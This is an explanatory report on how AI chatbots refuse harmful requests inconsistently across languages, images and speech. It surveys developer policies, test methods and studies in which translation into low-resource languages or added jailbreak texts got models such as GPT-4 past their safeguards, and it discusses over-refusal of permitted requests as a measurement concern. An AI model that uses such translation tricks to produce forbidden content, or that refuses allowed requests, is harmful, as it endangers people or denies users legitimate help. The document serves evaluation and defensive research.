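# Inconsistent refusal of harmful requests across languages, images and speech

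## What the harm policies say and how inconsistent refusal is measured

Companies that build AI chatbots publish rules on what their models must not help with, such as developing weapons, sexually exploiting children or breaking into computer systems, and they train the models to decline such requests. However, researchers have often found that a model declines a harmful request in English but fulfils the same request in a *low-resource language*, one with little digital text for training, even if many people speak it. They have found similar differences when a request is made through an image or speech instead of typed text. Some models, though, are least safe in English.

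Someone who wants a forbidden answer can use free translation software to ask in another language. A person who speaks only a low-resource language may get a weaker safeguard than an English speaker, for example when asking a chatbot about suicide. Whether such a difference also breaks a promise depends on what the developers have committed to.

### Rules for users and rules for models

A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a service, and the developer can suspend anyone who breaks it. Some developers also publish a document on how the model should respond, including when it should refuse. OpenAI calls this document the Model Spec, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its own a constitution.

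The usage policies apply very broadly. The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) that takes effect on November 20, 2026, governs any "use of OpenAI services" and forbids weapons development, the promotion of self-harm and malicious cyber activity, among many other things. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to "anyone who submits inputs" to the company's products, and its main list of prohibitions covers "all users and use cases". Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) restricts "your interactions with generative AI" in the Google products that refer to it.

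None of these scope clauses mentions a language or a medium, and no prohibition in OpenAI's list or Anthropic's universal list is looser when the request is in Thai or in a photograph. This omission is hard to read as a gap in the rules, because the policies define a prohibited use by what a person is trying to do. Using a chatbot to design a weapon is therefore still prohibited when the conversation is in Hausa.

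The developers also write down the exceptions they want. Anthropic may tailor its restrictions in contracts with government customers, and it lets security and life-science users apply for adjusted safeguards. OpenAI grants approved partners case-by-case exceptions and, according to its *Model Release Notes*, added principles for users aged 13 to 17 in December 2025. The rules therefore vary with who is asking and how old that person is, and a company that also wanted them to vary with language could have written that down.

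Developers that publish a model's weights (the parameters that anyone can download and run) have to put their rules in a licence. Meta attaches an acceptable use policy to its Llama models. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence that doesn't restrict harmful use. What a downloaded copy of R1 refuses depends only on its training.

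### Where language and medium enter the Model Spec

The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) is more detailed than the usage policies and ranks rules by authority. "Root" rules, including the bans on weapons instructions and on help with crimes, hold whatever a developer or user writes, while "guideline" rules yield to context. Harmful content "written backwards, enciphered, in another language" counts as the same content given directly, so a model that answers with weapons instructions in Welsh still breaks the ban. The Model Spec has no separate rule for the language of the request, and hardly needs one, since the ban applies to what the model produces. OpenAI also commits that in ChatGPT and its other consumer products, localization (adapting a product to a particular country or market) "should never override" any rule above guideline level, except where local law requires it.

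Images and audio fall under the same rules, because the Spec's definition of a message includes both. The rule against erotica and extreme gore explicitly lists text, audio and visual content.

The Spec has one separate rule for images, but it concerns the authority of instructions rather than harm. By default, the model should treat any instruction inside an image or attached file as information, and follow it only if the user's own unquoted text gives it authority. This is meant to stop a stranger's hidden instructions from taking control of the model. It also gives the model another reason not to comply with a harmful request written inside an image. How the default applies to speech is less clear. It covers "multimodal data", which taken literally would include the user's own voice, yet in the Spec's examples of video calls the model treats the caller's questions as ordinary requests.

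OpenAI wants the model to translate restricted text that a user supplies, provided that it adds no new harmful detail, because someone who already has the text gains little from a second version. This exception never covers sexual content involving minors. Testers need to distinguish requests written in another language from requests for translation into one, because a model may be following the Spec when it translates text that the Spec would forbid it to compose.

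These passages come from the October 2025 version. The OpenAI release notes list revisions in December 2025 and August 2026, and neither summary includes a change on language or medium.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, by contrast, relies mostly on trained judgment and reserves firm rules for a few hard constraints, such as never giving significant help to a bioweapons attack. It was written for the company's "mainline, general-access Claude models", and its aim is behaviour that is safe and beneficial "across all circumstances". An outsider can check an answer against a particular rule in the Model Spec. Testing against the constitution is harder because its reliance on judgment leaves more room to argue over whether a given answer was wrong.

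Neither company claims to have met its standard. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution’s ideals". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons why its models fall short of the Spec. Training can lag behind a revision of the text or accidentally teach the wrong behaviour. It cannot cover every situation, and models may apply what they learn to new situations in ways OpenAI did not intend. These last two problems are likely causes when a model refuses a request in English but complies with it in Zulu. By the developers' own standards, this inconsistency is a defect, so they cannot defend it as a policy choice.

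### Lists of supported languages

Some model cards, the technical descriptions that developers publish with their models, list the languages that the developer supports. In the card for Llama 3.1, a family of open-weight models from July 2024, Meta lists eight: English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi, Spanish and Thai. Meta puts use in other languages out of scope, although the models were trained on more than these eight. Because output in unsupported languages may not meet Meta's thresholds for safety and helpfulness, Meta strongly discourages developers from offering conversation in them without first training the model further and adding their own controls.

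The language list in the Llama 3.1 model card limits what Meta vouches for, but it does not permit harmful use in unlisted languages. Meta does not promise that the model's answers in Swahili will be good or even safe, so a firm that builds a Swahili chatbot on it is responsible for testing. The acceptable use policy has no matching language limit. It forbids people to use the model for weapons or for the exploitation of children, and a request in Swahili for either breaks the policy just as a request in English does.

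The list of supported languages still matters when comparing developers. Meta warned of poor results for Llama 3.1 in languages such as Swahili, whereas the same result for a model marketed to Swahili speakers would contradict its developer's claims. Studies should report supported and unsupported languages separately but include both, because models still answer in unsupported languages and malicious users won't limit themselves to the languages on the model card.

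### How a matched test works

To learn whether language or medium changes refusal, a tester has to hold everything else fixed, usually with a matched test. The tester collects a set of harmful requests, often a few hundred, in categories such as weapons, fraud and self-harm. The tester then prepares each request in English, in every other language under study and perhaps as a picture or a recording. Every version goes to the same model, with the same settings and in a fresh conversation, and the tester labels the answers. Because every condition uses the same requests, a difference between conditions cannot come from easier requests in one language.

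Test requests are hard to match across languages because a translation can lose the part that makes a request harmful. In one pair of examples in OpenAI's Model Spec, the model should calculate the volume of a spherical bomb when the user asks a bare geometry question, but decline when the user mentions an intention to build the bomb. If a translation blurs that intention, the model should answer, but the tester will wrongly record the answer as a failure to refuse. Images and recordings are also hard to match to text. An image of typed words carries the same request as the text, but a photograph with a short caption splits the request between two inputs, and a recording adds accent and background noise.

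Test results can also depend on which system receives the requests. OpenAI says its Model Spec describes "the model, not the entire product", and the product has further layers such as monitoring and policy enforcement. Anthropic runs real-time safeguards that can block an output. Google's help page *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes a mix of automated systems and human review that looks for misuse. A test through a consumer app may therefore measure several layers at once, while a test of downloaded weights measures the model alone. A gap in refusals in one setting is weak evidence of a gap in the other.

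The rules on outside testing of commercial models are somewhat unclear. OpenAI forbids "unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing its safeguards, but it permits "model evaluation and benchmarking" within limits in the passage on training other models. Anthropic requires prior authorization for deliberate attempts to make its models produce harmful outputs. Sending a commercial model several hundred harmful requests in Zulu could plausibly be allowed or forbidden under such rules.

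### Labels and judges

Testers then label the answers, and they need more labels than "refusal" and "harmful". In September 2025 OpenAI changed the refusal style in the Model Spec to what it calls safe completion, in which a model withholds the dangerous part of an answer and helps with whatever it safely can. Such an answer is neither a flat refusal nor harmful. Other answers are harmless only because the model did not understand the request, so it replies off topic, repeats the question or produces broken sentences. Counting this *incomprehension* as refusal overstates how cautious the model is.

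People who read the language well give the most trustworthy labels, but they are expensive and, for many languages, hard to find. Most large tests therefore use a *model judge*, a second language model that labels the first one's answers as safe or unsafe. But the judge may also read Swahili less well than English, which is the same weakness the test is meant to detect.

The effect of a weak judge is easy to calculate. Let u be the true share of unsafe answers, s the share of unsafe answers that the judge catches, and f the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. The rate that the tester observes is

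observed rate = s × u + f × (1 − u).

A model that answers unsafely 10% of the time in both English and Swahili can still appear inconsistent if the judge's accuracy differs between the two languages. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers in each language but catches 95% of unsafe answers in English and only 70% in Swahili, the tester observes unsafe rates of 10.4% in English and 7.9% in Swahili. The model then looks safer in Swahili than it is. If the judge instead catches 95% of unsafe answers in both languages but wrongly flags 8% of safe Swahili answers, perhaps because of clumsy phrasing, the observed Swahili rate is 16.7%, while the English rate stays at 10.4%. Checking the judge against human labels is useful only if the tester does it separately in each language.

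### The measures

The *refusal rate* is the share of harmful requests that a model declines to fulfil. The *unsafe-response rate* is the share that get a harmful answer; many papers call it the attack success rate or the jailbreak success rate. The two rates do not add up to 100%, because neither counts safe completions or responses that show the model did not understand the request.

The *language gap* is the unsafe-response rate in another language minus the rate in English, on matched requests. The *modality gap* is the rate for images or speech minus the rate for text, also on matched requests. A positive gap means the model is less safe in the other language or modality. A negative language gap, called an *English reversal*, means the model is less safe in English. Some studies instead report a *conditional bypass rate*, which is calculated only on requests the model handled safely in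 English.

If a model misunderstands some harmful requests in a language, its unsafe-response rate can hide a gap in refusal between that language and others. For example, a hypothetical model might receive 100 harmful requests in a low-resource language, refuse 60, misunderstand 30 and answer 10 harmfully. Its unsafe-response rate is 10%, but the rate among the 70 requests it understood is about 14%. If the developer improves the model's command of the language and changes nothing else, the overall rate should climb towards 14%, and the model will wrongly seem to have become less safe.

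The opposite error is *over-refusal*, declining a request that the policy allows. For example, OpenAI's Model Spec marks refusing the bare geometry question about the bomb as a violation. A model that refused every message in Swahili would have an unsafe-response rate of zero in Swahili but would be useless in that language. To tell good judgment from unwillingness to answer, a tester needs a second matched set, made of requests that sound dangerous but are not.

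### Largest gap and least safe

Suppose that a tester runs a matched test on two invented models and gets the following unsafe-response rates.

| | English | Swahili | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 10% | 8 | 5 |
| Model B | 30% | 35% | 5 | about 1.2 |

Model A has the larger gap between English and Swahili, both in percentage points and as a ratio, but model B is less safe in both languages. Out of 1,000 harmful requests in Swahili, A answers 100 and B answers 350. A Swahili speaker who wants the safer model should choose A despite its larger gap. An engineer who wants to know which model's safety training carries over worse from English to Swahili would look at A first. A headline about which model has the largest gap can easily mislead readers about which is least safe, and vice versa.

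A model that fulfils every harmful request in every language has a gap of zero but is consistently unsafe. The comparison between models also depends on the scale. Model A's share of safe answers falls from 98% to 90%, a relative loss of about 8%, and model B's falls from 70% to 65%, a relative loss of about 7%. These losses are nearly equal, but the share of unsafe answers rises fivefold for model A, from 2% to 10%, and by only about a sixth for model B, from 30% to 35%. Readers cannot see this from a ratio or a gap alone, so studies should also report the rates themselves.

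Gaps are also harder to measure than levels. With 100 requests in each language, and treating the samples as independent, the 95% margin of error on B's lead over A in English is about 9 points. The lead is 28 points, so there is little doubt about which model is less safe. B's language gap is 5 points with a margin of about 13, so the test cannot show that the gap exists. A's measured gap is 3 points larger than B's, but the margin on that difference is more than 14 points. Using the same requests in both languages narrows these margins, by an amount that depends on how often a model treats the two versions of a request alike. If the samples were independent, the tester would need roughly 2,300 requests per language to distinguish a 3-point difference between the two gaps from chance.

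## The 2023 translation test of GPT-4 and later repeats

In October 2023, three computer scientists at Brown University reported that GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, answered many harmful requests when the requests were translated. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) reported an unsafe-response rate of under 1% in English and 79% in low-resource languages. (To jailbreak a model is to get it to answer something its developer trained it to refuse.) However, the two figures measure different things, and the rate in any single language was much lower than 79%.

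### The test and its labels

Yong and colleagues took 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a public set of test requests written by a language model. They translated each one into twelve languages with Google Translate, sent the translations to the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and translated the answers back into English. They also sent the English originals as a baseline. Their settings removed most of the randomness from GPT-4's answers, so repeating a request would have changed little.

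People then sorted the answers into three groups. An answer counted as unsafe if it stayed on topic and either encouraged the harm or proposed at least one applicable step towards it. The second group was refusals, including replies that the model did not understand the language. The third group, "unclear", contained nonsense, misreadings and remarks that neither helped nor refused. For example, GPT-4 sometimes misread a request for a hacking script as a request for a theatre script.

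The table gives the unsafe-response rates and groups the languages by how much text and labelled data exist for each. The averages are simple means of the four rates.

| Group | Rate in each language | Average | Unsafe in at least one of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource | Zulu 53.1%, Scots Gaelic 43.1%, Hmong 28.9%, Guarani 16.0% | 35.2% | 79.0% |
| Mid-resource | Bengali 13.3%, Thai 10.4%, Hebrew 7.1%, Ukrainian 2.3% | 8.3% | 21.9% |
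| High-resource | Hindi 6.5%, Arabic 3.7%, Chinese 2.7%, Italian 0.6% | 3.4% | 11.0% |
| English | 1.0% | | |

### Where the 79% comes from

The 79% is the share of requests that got an unsafe answer in at least one of the four low-resource languages. Yong and colleagues chose this measure with an attacker in mind who can switch languages until one works.

Trying several languages raises the total quickly. Suppose that a model answers 40% of harmful requests in each of three languages, and that its answers in one language are independent of its answers in the others. It then fails to answer 60% in each language, and the share that it answers at least once is

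1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78%.

The same calculation with the four measured rates gives 84%, a little above the actual 79%, so the sets of requests that succeeded in each language overlapped only slightly more than they would by chance. Of the 520 requests, 244 did not get an unsafe answer in Zulu, but 135 of those 244 got one in Scots Gaelic, Hmong or Guarani.

The 79% any-language rate is the right one for judging what a determined attacker could get. For a Zulu speaker who uses only Zulu, the rate is 53%. The English figure is also a single-language rate, so it should be compared with the 53% or the 35% average, not the 79%. The gap with English is then 52 points for Zulu and 15 for Guarani. The main finding therefore holds, but the headline figure overstates the gap for speakers of any one language.

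The same correction applies to the claim that translation matches or beats established jailbreaks. Yong and colleagues tried four of these jailbreaks, and the best, a scripted English prompt, worked on 56% of requests. They tried that prompt once per request but made four attempts with translations. Translation into Zulu alone worked about as often as the scripted prompt.

GPT-4's poor command of some languages probably hid part of the problem. In Hmong, two thirds of its answers were unclear and fewer than 5% were refusals. Among the clear answers, the unsafe share was 86% in Hmong, 76% in Zulu, 49% in Scots Gaelic and 47% in Guarani. Hmong looks safer than Zulu in the table largely because GPT-4 so often failed to give a relevant answer in Hmong.

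The test counted an answer as unsafe if it contained even one applicable step, so an unsafe answer did not have to be useful. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce the Scots Gaelic result and got answers that were "generally vacuous or incoherent". *How to evaluate jailbreak methods* (Bowen, Emmons and colleagues, 2024), by the same team, reports that GPT-4's answer to the original paper's main example began much like the published excerpt but stayed too vague to help anyone. The labelling rule may explain much of this disagreement. The Scots Gaelic rate of 43% is better evidence of how often GPT-4 would attempt an answer than of how much its answers would have helped a criminal.

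AdvBench is also repetitive. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of its 520 requests are for bomb-making instructions, so a weakness on that topic counts many times.

### Ordinary use and deliberate misuse

In the same month, Deng, Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba and universities in Singapore and Hong Kong published *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023), a similar test with better translations. They wanted to distinguish people who write in their own language from people who deliberately try to defeat a safeguard.

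They began with a pilot of 15 requests from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which they machine-translated into 30 languages. ChatGPT, running the older GPT-3.5 model, gave unsafe answers to about 11% of the requests in high-resource languages and 55% in low-resource ones. The percentages themselves mean little, because the pilot had only 15 requests, all designed to get past safeguards, but the difference was large enough to justify building a larger dataset.

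Deng and colleagues built that dataset, MultiJail, by adding 300 opening lines from conversations in which Anthropic's testers had tried to provoke harmful answers. Native speakers translated all 315 requests into nine languages, and other native speakers checked a random sample, with a target pass rate of over 97%. Later studies reused MultiJail, but researchers have since found errors in it.

The team sent each request by itself to imitate ordinary use, and with a known English jailbreak text in front of it to imitate deliberate misuse. Even the "ordinary" requests came mostly from testers trying to get harmful answers, so the results estimate how a model responds to a harmful question in Bengali, not how often Bengali speakers come across harmful answers.

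When the requests were sent by themselves, GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of them in English, 3.6% in high-resource languages, 4.1% in medium-resource languages and 10.2% in low-resource languages. ChatGPT's rates were 0.6%, 4.3%, 11.3% and 14.9%. Both models did worst in Bengali, GPT-4 at 12.7% and ChatGPT at 28.3%. Resource level predicted the group averages better than the rates for individual languages. For example, ChatGPT's rate was 7.9% in both Swahili, a low-resource language, and Vietnamese, which the team classed as high-resource.

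The jailbreak text had a larger effect than translation. It raised GPT-4's unsafe-response rate from 1% to 28% in English, and from 6% to 41% on average in the nine other languages. The language gap grew from 5 points to 12, but the steady rise in unsafe responses from high- to low-resource languages mostly disappeared. Deng and colleagues suggest that the jailbreak text dominates the model's decision, so language has less influence.

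They also counted requests that got an unsafe answer in at least one of the nine languages. For GPT-4, these made up 27.3% of requests in ordinary use, compared with an average of 6% for a single language. With the jailbreak text, they made up 79.05%. The closeness to the 79.04% that Yong and colleagues reported is a coincidence, because their translated requests included no jailbreak text.

The two teams tested the same version of GPT-4 and used five of the same non-English languages, so their results can be checked against each other.

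| Language | Yong and colleagues | Deng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 13.3% | 12.7% |
| Thai | 10.4% | 5.1% |
| Arabic | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Chinese | 2.7% | 3.5% |
| Italian | 0.6% | 2.5% |

Apart from Thai, the two tests agree closely, though they used different requests, translators and judges. This suggests that the gap between the headline figures of 79% and 6% comes mostly from which languages each paper tested and how it counted successes. Deng and colleagues did not test Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong or Guarani. The papers also classify Bengali differently, as mid-resource in one and low-resource in the other.

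Bad machine translation is also unlikely to explain the gap, at least in these nine languages. When Deng and colleagues replaced the human translations with machine ones, ChatGPT's average rate rose only from 10.2% to 11.2%.

Their labels are less certain because GPT-4 labelled the answers, including its own, after Google Translate had translated them into English. In the pilot, its labels agreed closely with those of human labellers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). But the human labellers also read the English translations, so this check could not detect meaning lost in translation.

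Results were more mixed for three models with downloadable weights. Vicuna, which had no specific safety training, gave unsafe answers to 57% of requests in English and 23% in Bengali. This reverses the usual pattern, but three quarters of Vicuna's Bengali answers were incoherent or irrelevant, so the lower rate is not evidence of safety. Llama 2, an earlier Meta model, averaged only 3% outside English, with 22% of its answers invalid. SeaLLM-v2, built for Southeast Asian languages, gave unsafe answers to 4% of requests in Thai and 30% in Swahili.

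### More harmful and less relevant answers

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, measured harmful answers separately from failures to understand the request. They translated AdvBench requests with NLLB, a translation model from Meta, then tested GPT-4 on them and used GPT-4 to judge the answers. Their "following rate" is the share of all answers that were relevant, and their "harmful rate" is the share of those relevant answers that were harmful.

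In nine high-resource languages, the harmful rate was 0–2% and the following rate was 98–100%. In nine low-resource languages, among them Hausa, Igbo and Maori, the harmful rate was 25–38% and the following rate was 65–82%. GPT-4 therefore misunderstood more requests in the low-resource languages and was much less likely to refuse the ones it understood. The paper's introduction gives 35% and 80% for these languages, but the rates in its table average about 30% and 74%.

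Multiplying the two rates for each language gives the share of all requests that received an unsafe response. The worst case is Igbo, at about 27% (38% of 72%), and the average over the nine languages is about 22%.

The studies' results still differ after the conversion. The converted figure for Javanese is 27%, whereas Deng and colleagues measured 11% for GPT-4 in the same language. GPT-4 was the judge in both cases, but the requests and translations were different, and either could have caused the gap.

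### Later repeats

By mid-2024 OpenAI had released GPT-4o, which it presented as stronger in languages other than English. In *Multilingual Blending*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2024) machine-translated 120 plainly malicious requests, some from AdvBench and MultiJail, into eleven languages. GPT-4o gave no unsafe answers in English. It gave the most in Greek and Filipino, with 7 unsafe answers to the 120 requests (5.8%) in each language.

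Song and colleagues tested none of the four low-resource languages from the 2023 paper, so those lower rates are not directly comparable with Zulu's 53%. They classed Polish and Romanian as "extremely low-resource", although both have far more digital text than Hmong. In the three non-English languages that Deng and colleagues also tested, GPT-4o's rate was 3.3% in Chinese, against 3.5% for GPT-4; 2.5% in Vietnamese, against 4.8%; and 1.7% in Korean, against 3.8%. With 120 requests, each difference amounts to three answers or fewer.

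Song and colleagues used Perspective API as the judge, which may also have missed some harm. The tool was designed to detect toxic comments, and calm, polite instructions for a crime may not look toxic. Souly and colleagues found that a comparable tool, OpenAI's moderation filter, scored jailbreak answers as less harmful than human labellers did.

In the most recent repeat, *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small model in Meta's Llama 3.1 family, with requests from HarmBench, another public test set. The model gave no unsafe answers to 75 requests in English. It gave 35 unsafe answers out of 375 (9.3%) to the same requests in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, with five to eight in each language.

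This gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Gaikwad reports a p-value of 0.0013, though that treats the 375 results as independent when they come from 75 requests repeated in five languages. Even comparing only Tagalog, which had five unsafe answers, with English, which had none, gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.03. The size of the gap is much less certain. With no unsafe answers to 75 requests, the true rate of unsafe answers in English could still be almost 5%. A small model, Llama-Guard-3-1B, labelled the answers, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba answers it marked as unsafe.

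Of the five languages, Meta lists only Hindi as supported for Llama 3.1. The model gave seven unsafe answers in Hindi, about as many as in the four unsupported languages, so in this test official support did not mean that the model refused as often as it did in English.

HarmBench's "contextual" requests, which come with a passage of background text, made up a third of the test but produced 24 of the 35 unsafe answers.

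### Why the figures do not form a trend

The headline figures are 79% in 2023, at most 6% in 2024 and 9% in 2026. Gaikwad reads the fall from 79% to 9.3% as consistent with "two more years of multilingual safety training". But Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, only nine months after the GPT-4 paper, and a Meta model's behavior cannot show whether OpenAI's training improved.

The two tests also counted success differently. The 79% is the share of requests that succeeded in at least one of four languages, while the 9.3% is the average success rate per language across five. Counted the first way, the Llama rate would be between 11%, if the same requests succeeded in every language, and 47%, if different requests succeeded in each. In Hindi and Bengali, the two non-English languages that both tests covered, the average rate did not fall. It was 9.9% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 10.0% for Llama-3.1-8B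 in 2026.

That match doesn't prove that progress stalled either, because almost everything else differs between the tests. The table shows the converted rates for Shen and colleagues.

| Test | Model | Requests | Translator | Judge | Single-language rates outside English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yong and colleagues | GPT-4 | AdvBench, 520 | Google Translate | People | 0.6–53% |
| Deng and colleagues | GPT-4 | MultiJail, 315 | Native speakers | GPT-4 | 2.5–13% |
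| Shen and colleagues | GPT-4 | AdvBench | NLLB | GPT-4 | 0–27% |
| Song and colleagues | GPT-4o | Mixed, 120 | Google Translate | Perspective API | 0.8–6% |
| Gaikwad | Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench, 75 | NLLB | Llama Guard | 7–11% |

Each of these choices can change the result. The three GPT-4 rows have maximum rates of 53%, 13% and 27%, so rates can differ this much even without a change of model.

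Comparing models within one study is more reliable, because the requests, languages and judge stay the same. Deng and colleagues found that outside English, ChatGPT responded unsafely 10.2% of the time on average, and GPT-4 6.0%. Song and colleagues found average rates over eleven languages of 9.5% for GPT-3.5 and 3.5% for GPT-4o. In both tests, OpenAI's stronger model refused more consistently than its weaker one, but neither test included Zulu or Hmong, the languages in which GPT-4's safeguards had been weakest.

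## Five developers' models compared in ten languages

Four researchers at Stanford compared five developers' models within a single study in May 2026 and revised their paper in August. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, gave the 315 MultiJail requests, in English and nine other languages, to GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok models. (Grok is made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.)

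The developers' models differed in the direction of the language gap as well as its size. GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese, much as the 2023 tests would suggest, but every version of Grok and DeepSeek in the study was least safe in English.

Most people in the field would not have predicted the second result. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes lower-resource languages as the ones "where safety training is weakest" in its issue brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). Mustafa and Wu cite the S-Eval benchmark, in which safety scores were 55.85% in Chinese and 46.15% in Swahili.

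### Sixteen models at four settings

The study covers 16 models in 61 configurations, where a configuration is one model at one combination of sampling settings. Language models choose each word partly at random, and these settings let the person running the model control how random the choice is. Temperature makes unlikely words more or less probable, and top-p excludes the least likely words. Zhang and colleagues used four combinations, with temperatures from 0.4 to 1.3. Sixteen models at four combinations would make 64 configurations, but three of the Anthropic ones are missing.

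For any one model, the unsafe-response rate varied by at most 2.5 percentage points between settings. The 61 configurations are therefore closer to 16 independent pieces of evidence, and even those 16 come from only five developers, with a single model from DeepSeek.

Nearly all of the 16 models are their developers' smaller or faster ones, such as GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 Fast. Larger models from the same companies may behave differently.

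Each configuration received each request ten times in each language, which gives 315 × 10 × 10 × 61, or about 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 scored every response from 0 to 5. Scores of 4 and 5 counted as safe, and a 4 could include general information that nobody could act on. Scores of 1 to 3 counted as unsafe, so a refusal that included some useful detail was unsafe. The analysis excluded the 0.7% of responses that scored 0 because they were irrelevant, incoherent or missing.

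### One run or ten

A model can refuse a request on one attempt and fulfil it on the next. If it answers a request unsafely three times in ten, a test that runs each request once will record either a safe or an unsafe answer, and both results misstate that rate. Over hundreds of requests these errors mostly cancel out, so a single run of each still gives a fair estimate of the overall rate of unsafe answers. It is much less reliable for identifying which requests the model tends to answer unsafely.

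Zhang and colleagues used simulated data to estimate how the number of runs per request affects the results. The main pattern in the answers accounted for 24% of the variation with one run, 73% with ten and over 85% with thirty or more. They chose ten runs as a compromise between accuracy and cost.

Javanese, Bengali and Swahili had the largest shares of requests that models sometimes refused and sometimes answered, and English had the smallest. Repeating each request therefore matters most outside English, because a single run is least reliable in the languages where researchers most want to measure a gap.

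The study's rates are averages over the ten runs, so they describe a user who asks once. Repeating a request raises the odds of getting an unsafe answer, as switching languages does. If a request gets an unsafe answer 10% of the time, ten independent tries have about a 65% chance of producing at least one.

### Separating the model, the request and the language

An unsafe answer in Swahili could mean that the model is generally careless, that the request is hard, or that something goes wrong specifically in Swahili. The unsafe-response rate doesn't distinguish between these explanations, so Zhang and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and exam questions' difficulty at the same time. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, by Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, applied the same method to eight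 safety benchmarks because overall benchmark scores are hard to interpret.

The formula for the probability of a safe answer is

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]).

σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. The first bracket describes the model and the second describes the difficulty of the test item.

| Symbol | What it isolates | Depends on |
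|---|---|---|
| θ | How reliably the model answers safely | Model |
| δ | How much better or worse the model does in this language | Model and language |
| β | How hard the request is to handle safely | Request |
| γ | How much harder the language makes requests in general | Language |
| τ | How much harder the language makes this particular request | Request and language |
| α | How sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones | Request |

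English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are all zero there. θ is therefore in effect a model's robustness in English, although the paper calls it "language-agnostic".

A worked case shows how the parts combine. Take θ = 0.92, the mean in the study. The other inputs are invented: α = 1, δ = 0 and β = −1. In English, the probability of a safe answer is

σ(0.92 + 1) = σ(1.92) ≈ 0.87.

Now put the same request in another language, with γ = 0.2 and τ = 0.5. The probability becomes

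σ(1.92 − 0.7) = σ(1.22) ≈ 0.77.

The chance of an unsafe answer rises from 13% to 23%. With γ alone it would rise only to 15%, so most of the increase comes from the mismatch between this request and this language. A larger α makes the curve steeper. At α = 2.72, the study's average, the same inputs give an unsafe answer 0.5% of the time in English and 3.5% in the other language.

The γ in this example is positive, but the values in the study appear to be negative. Zhang and colleagues count a request as harder in another language than in English only if τ is greater than the absolute value of γ, which makes sense only if γ is negative. A negative γ makes safe answers more likely outside English, while the average δ of −0.26 makes them less likely. A model's overall change from English to Thai depends on δ, γ and τ together, so a negative δ alone doesn't prove that the model is less safe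 in Thai.

The researchers could not tell from the data alone how to divide a change between γ and τ. If models do worse in Korean on every request, the cause could be a high γ or 315 high values of τ. They therefore assumed that most requests have a τ near zero and chose 40 "anchor" requests that seemed to behave alike in all ten languages. They tested this selection method on simulated data with known answers. In the simulations closest to their real data, 3% to 27% of the chosen anchors did not behave alike across languages, depending on how many such requests the data contained. The estimates of γ and τ are thus less certain than the unsafe-response rates, which don't depend on the anchors.

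The request and the model together predict whether an answer will be safe far better than the language alone. To compare these factors, the researchers hid a fifth of the data and tried to predict it using the full formula and simpler methods. They scored each method by how often it gave a randomly chosen safe answer a higher predicted chance of safety than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so guessing scores 0.5. Predictions based only on the language scored 0.53. Those based only on the model scored 0.70, and adding the language raised this to just 0.71. Predictions based on the request and the language scored 0.89, and the full formula scored 0.94.

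### Rates by developer

The table shows the unsafe-response rate, averaged over all ten languages, for each developer's safest and least safe configuration. The last column shows how many configurations were less safe in English than in any other language.

| Developer | Models | Configurations | Unsafe-response rate | Least safe in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | 2 | 5 | 2.3–4.4% | 2 |
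| DeepSeek | 1 | 4 | 2.9–3.0% | 4 |
| OpenAI (GPT) | 3 | 12 | 4.2–6.6% | 0 |
| Google (Gemini) | 6 | 24 | 3.5–11.8% | 0 |
| xAI (Grok) | 4 | 16 | 5.3–28.1% | 16 |

Zhang and colleagues describe DeepSeek as the least vulnerable family. That is true if each developer is judged by its worst configuration, but Claude 3 Haiku had the lowest single rate, 2.3%.

xAI's models differ more from one another than the other four developers differ from each other. Its safest configuration, a Grok 4 Fast model that reasons in writing before it answers, had a rate of 5.3%, within OpenAI's range. Its least safe, a Grok 4.1 Fast model that answers directly, had a rate of 28.1%. For anyone choosing a Grok model, the specific model matters more than xAI's average.

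Newer models were not always safer. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than Claude 3 Haiku, and the preview of Gemini 3 Flash did worse than Gemini 2.0 Flash, though GPT-4.1 mini did better than GPT-4o mini. The scoring may explain part of this, because a newer model that gives safe completions instead of flat refusals is more likely to include some detail that the judge counts as unsafe.

The differences between the middle-ranking developers are also small enough to depend on the choice of judge. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-5.2 as the judge, GPT-4o mini's unsafe-response rate rose from 6.6% to 9.7%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, it rose from about 6.5% to 7.8%, although Gemini gave Grok and DeepSeek lower rates than GPT-5.2 did. GPT-5.2 may therefore have been somewhat lenient towards a model from its own family. All three judges still ranked DeepSeek first, GPT-4o mini second and Grok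 third among the three configurations they compared.

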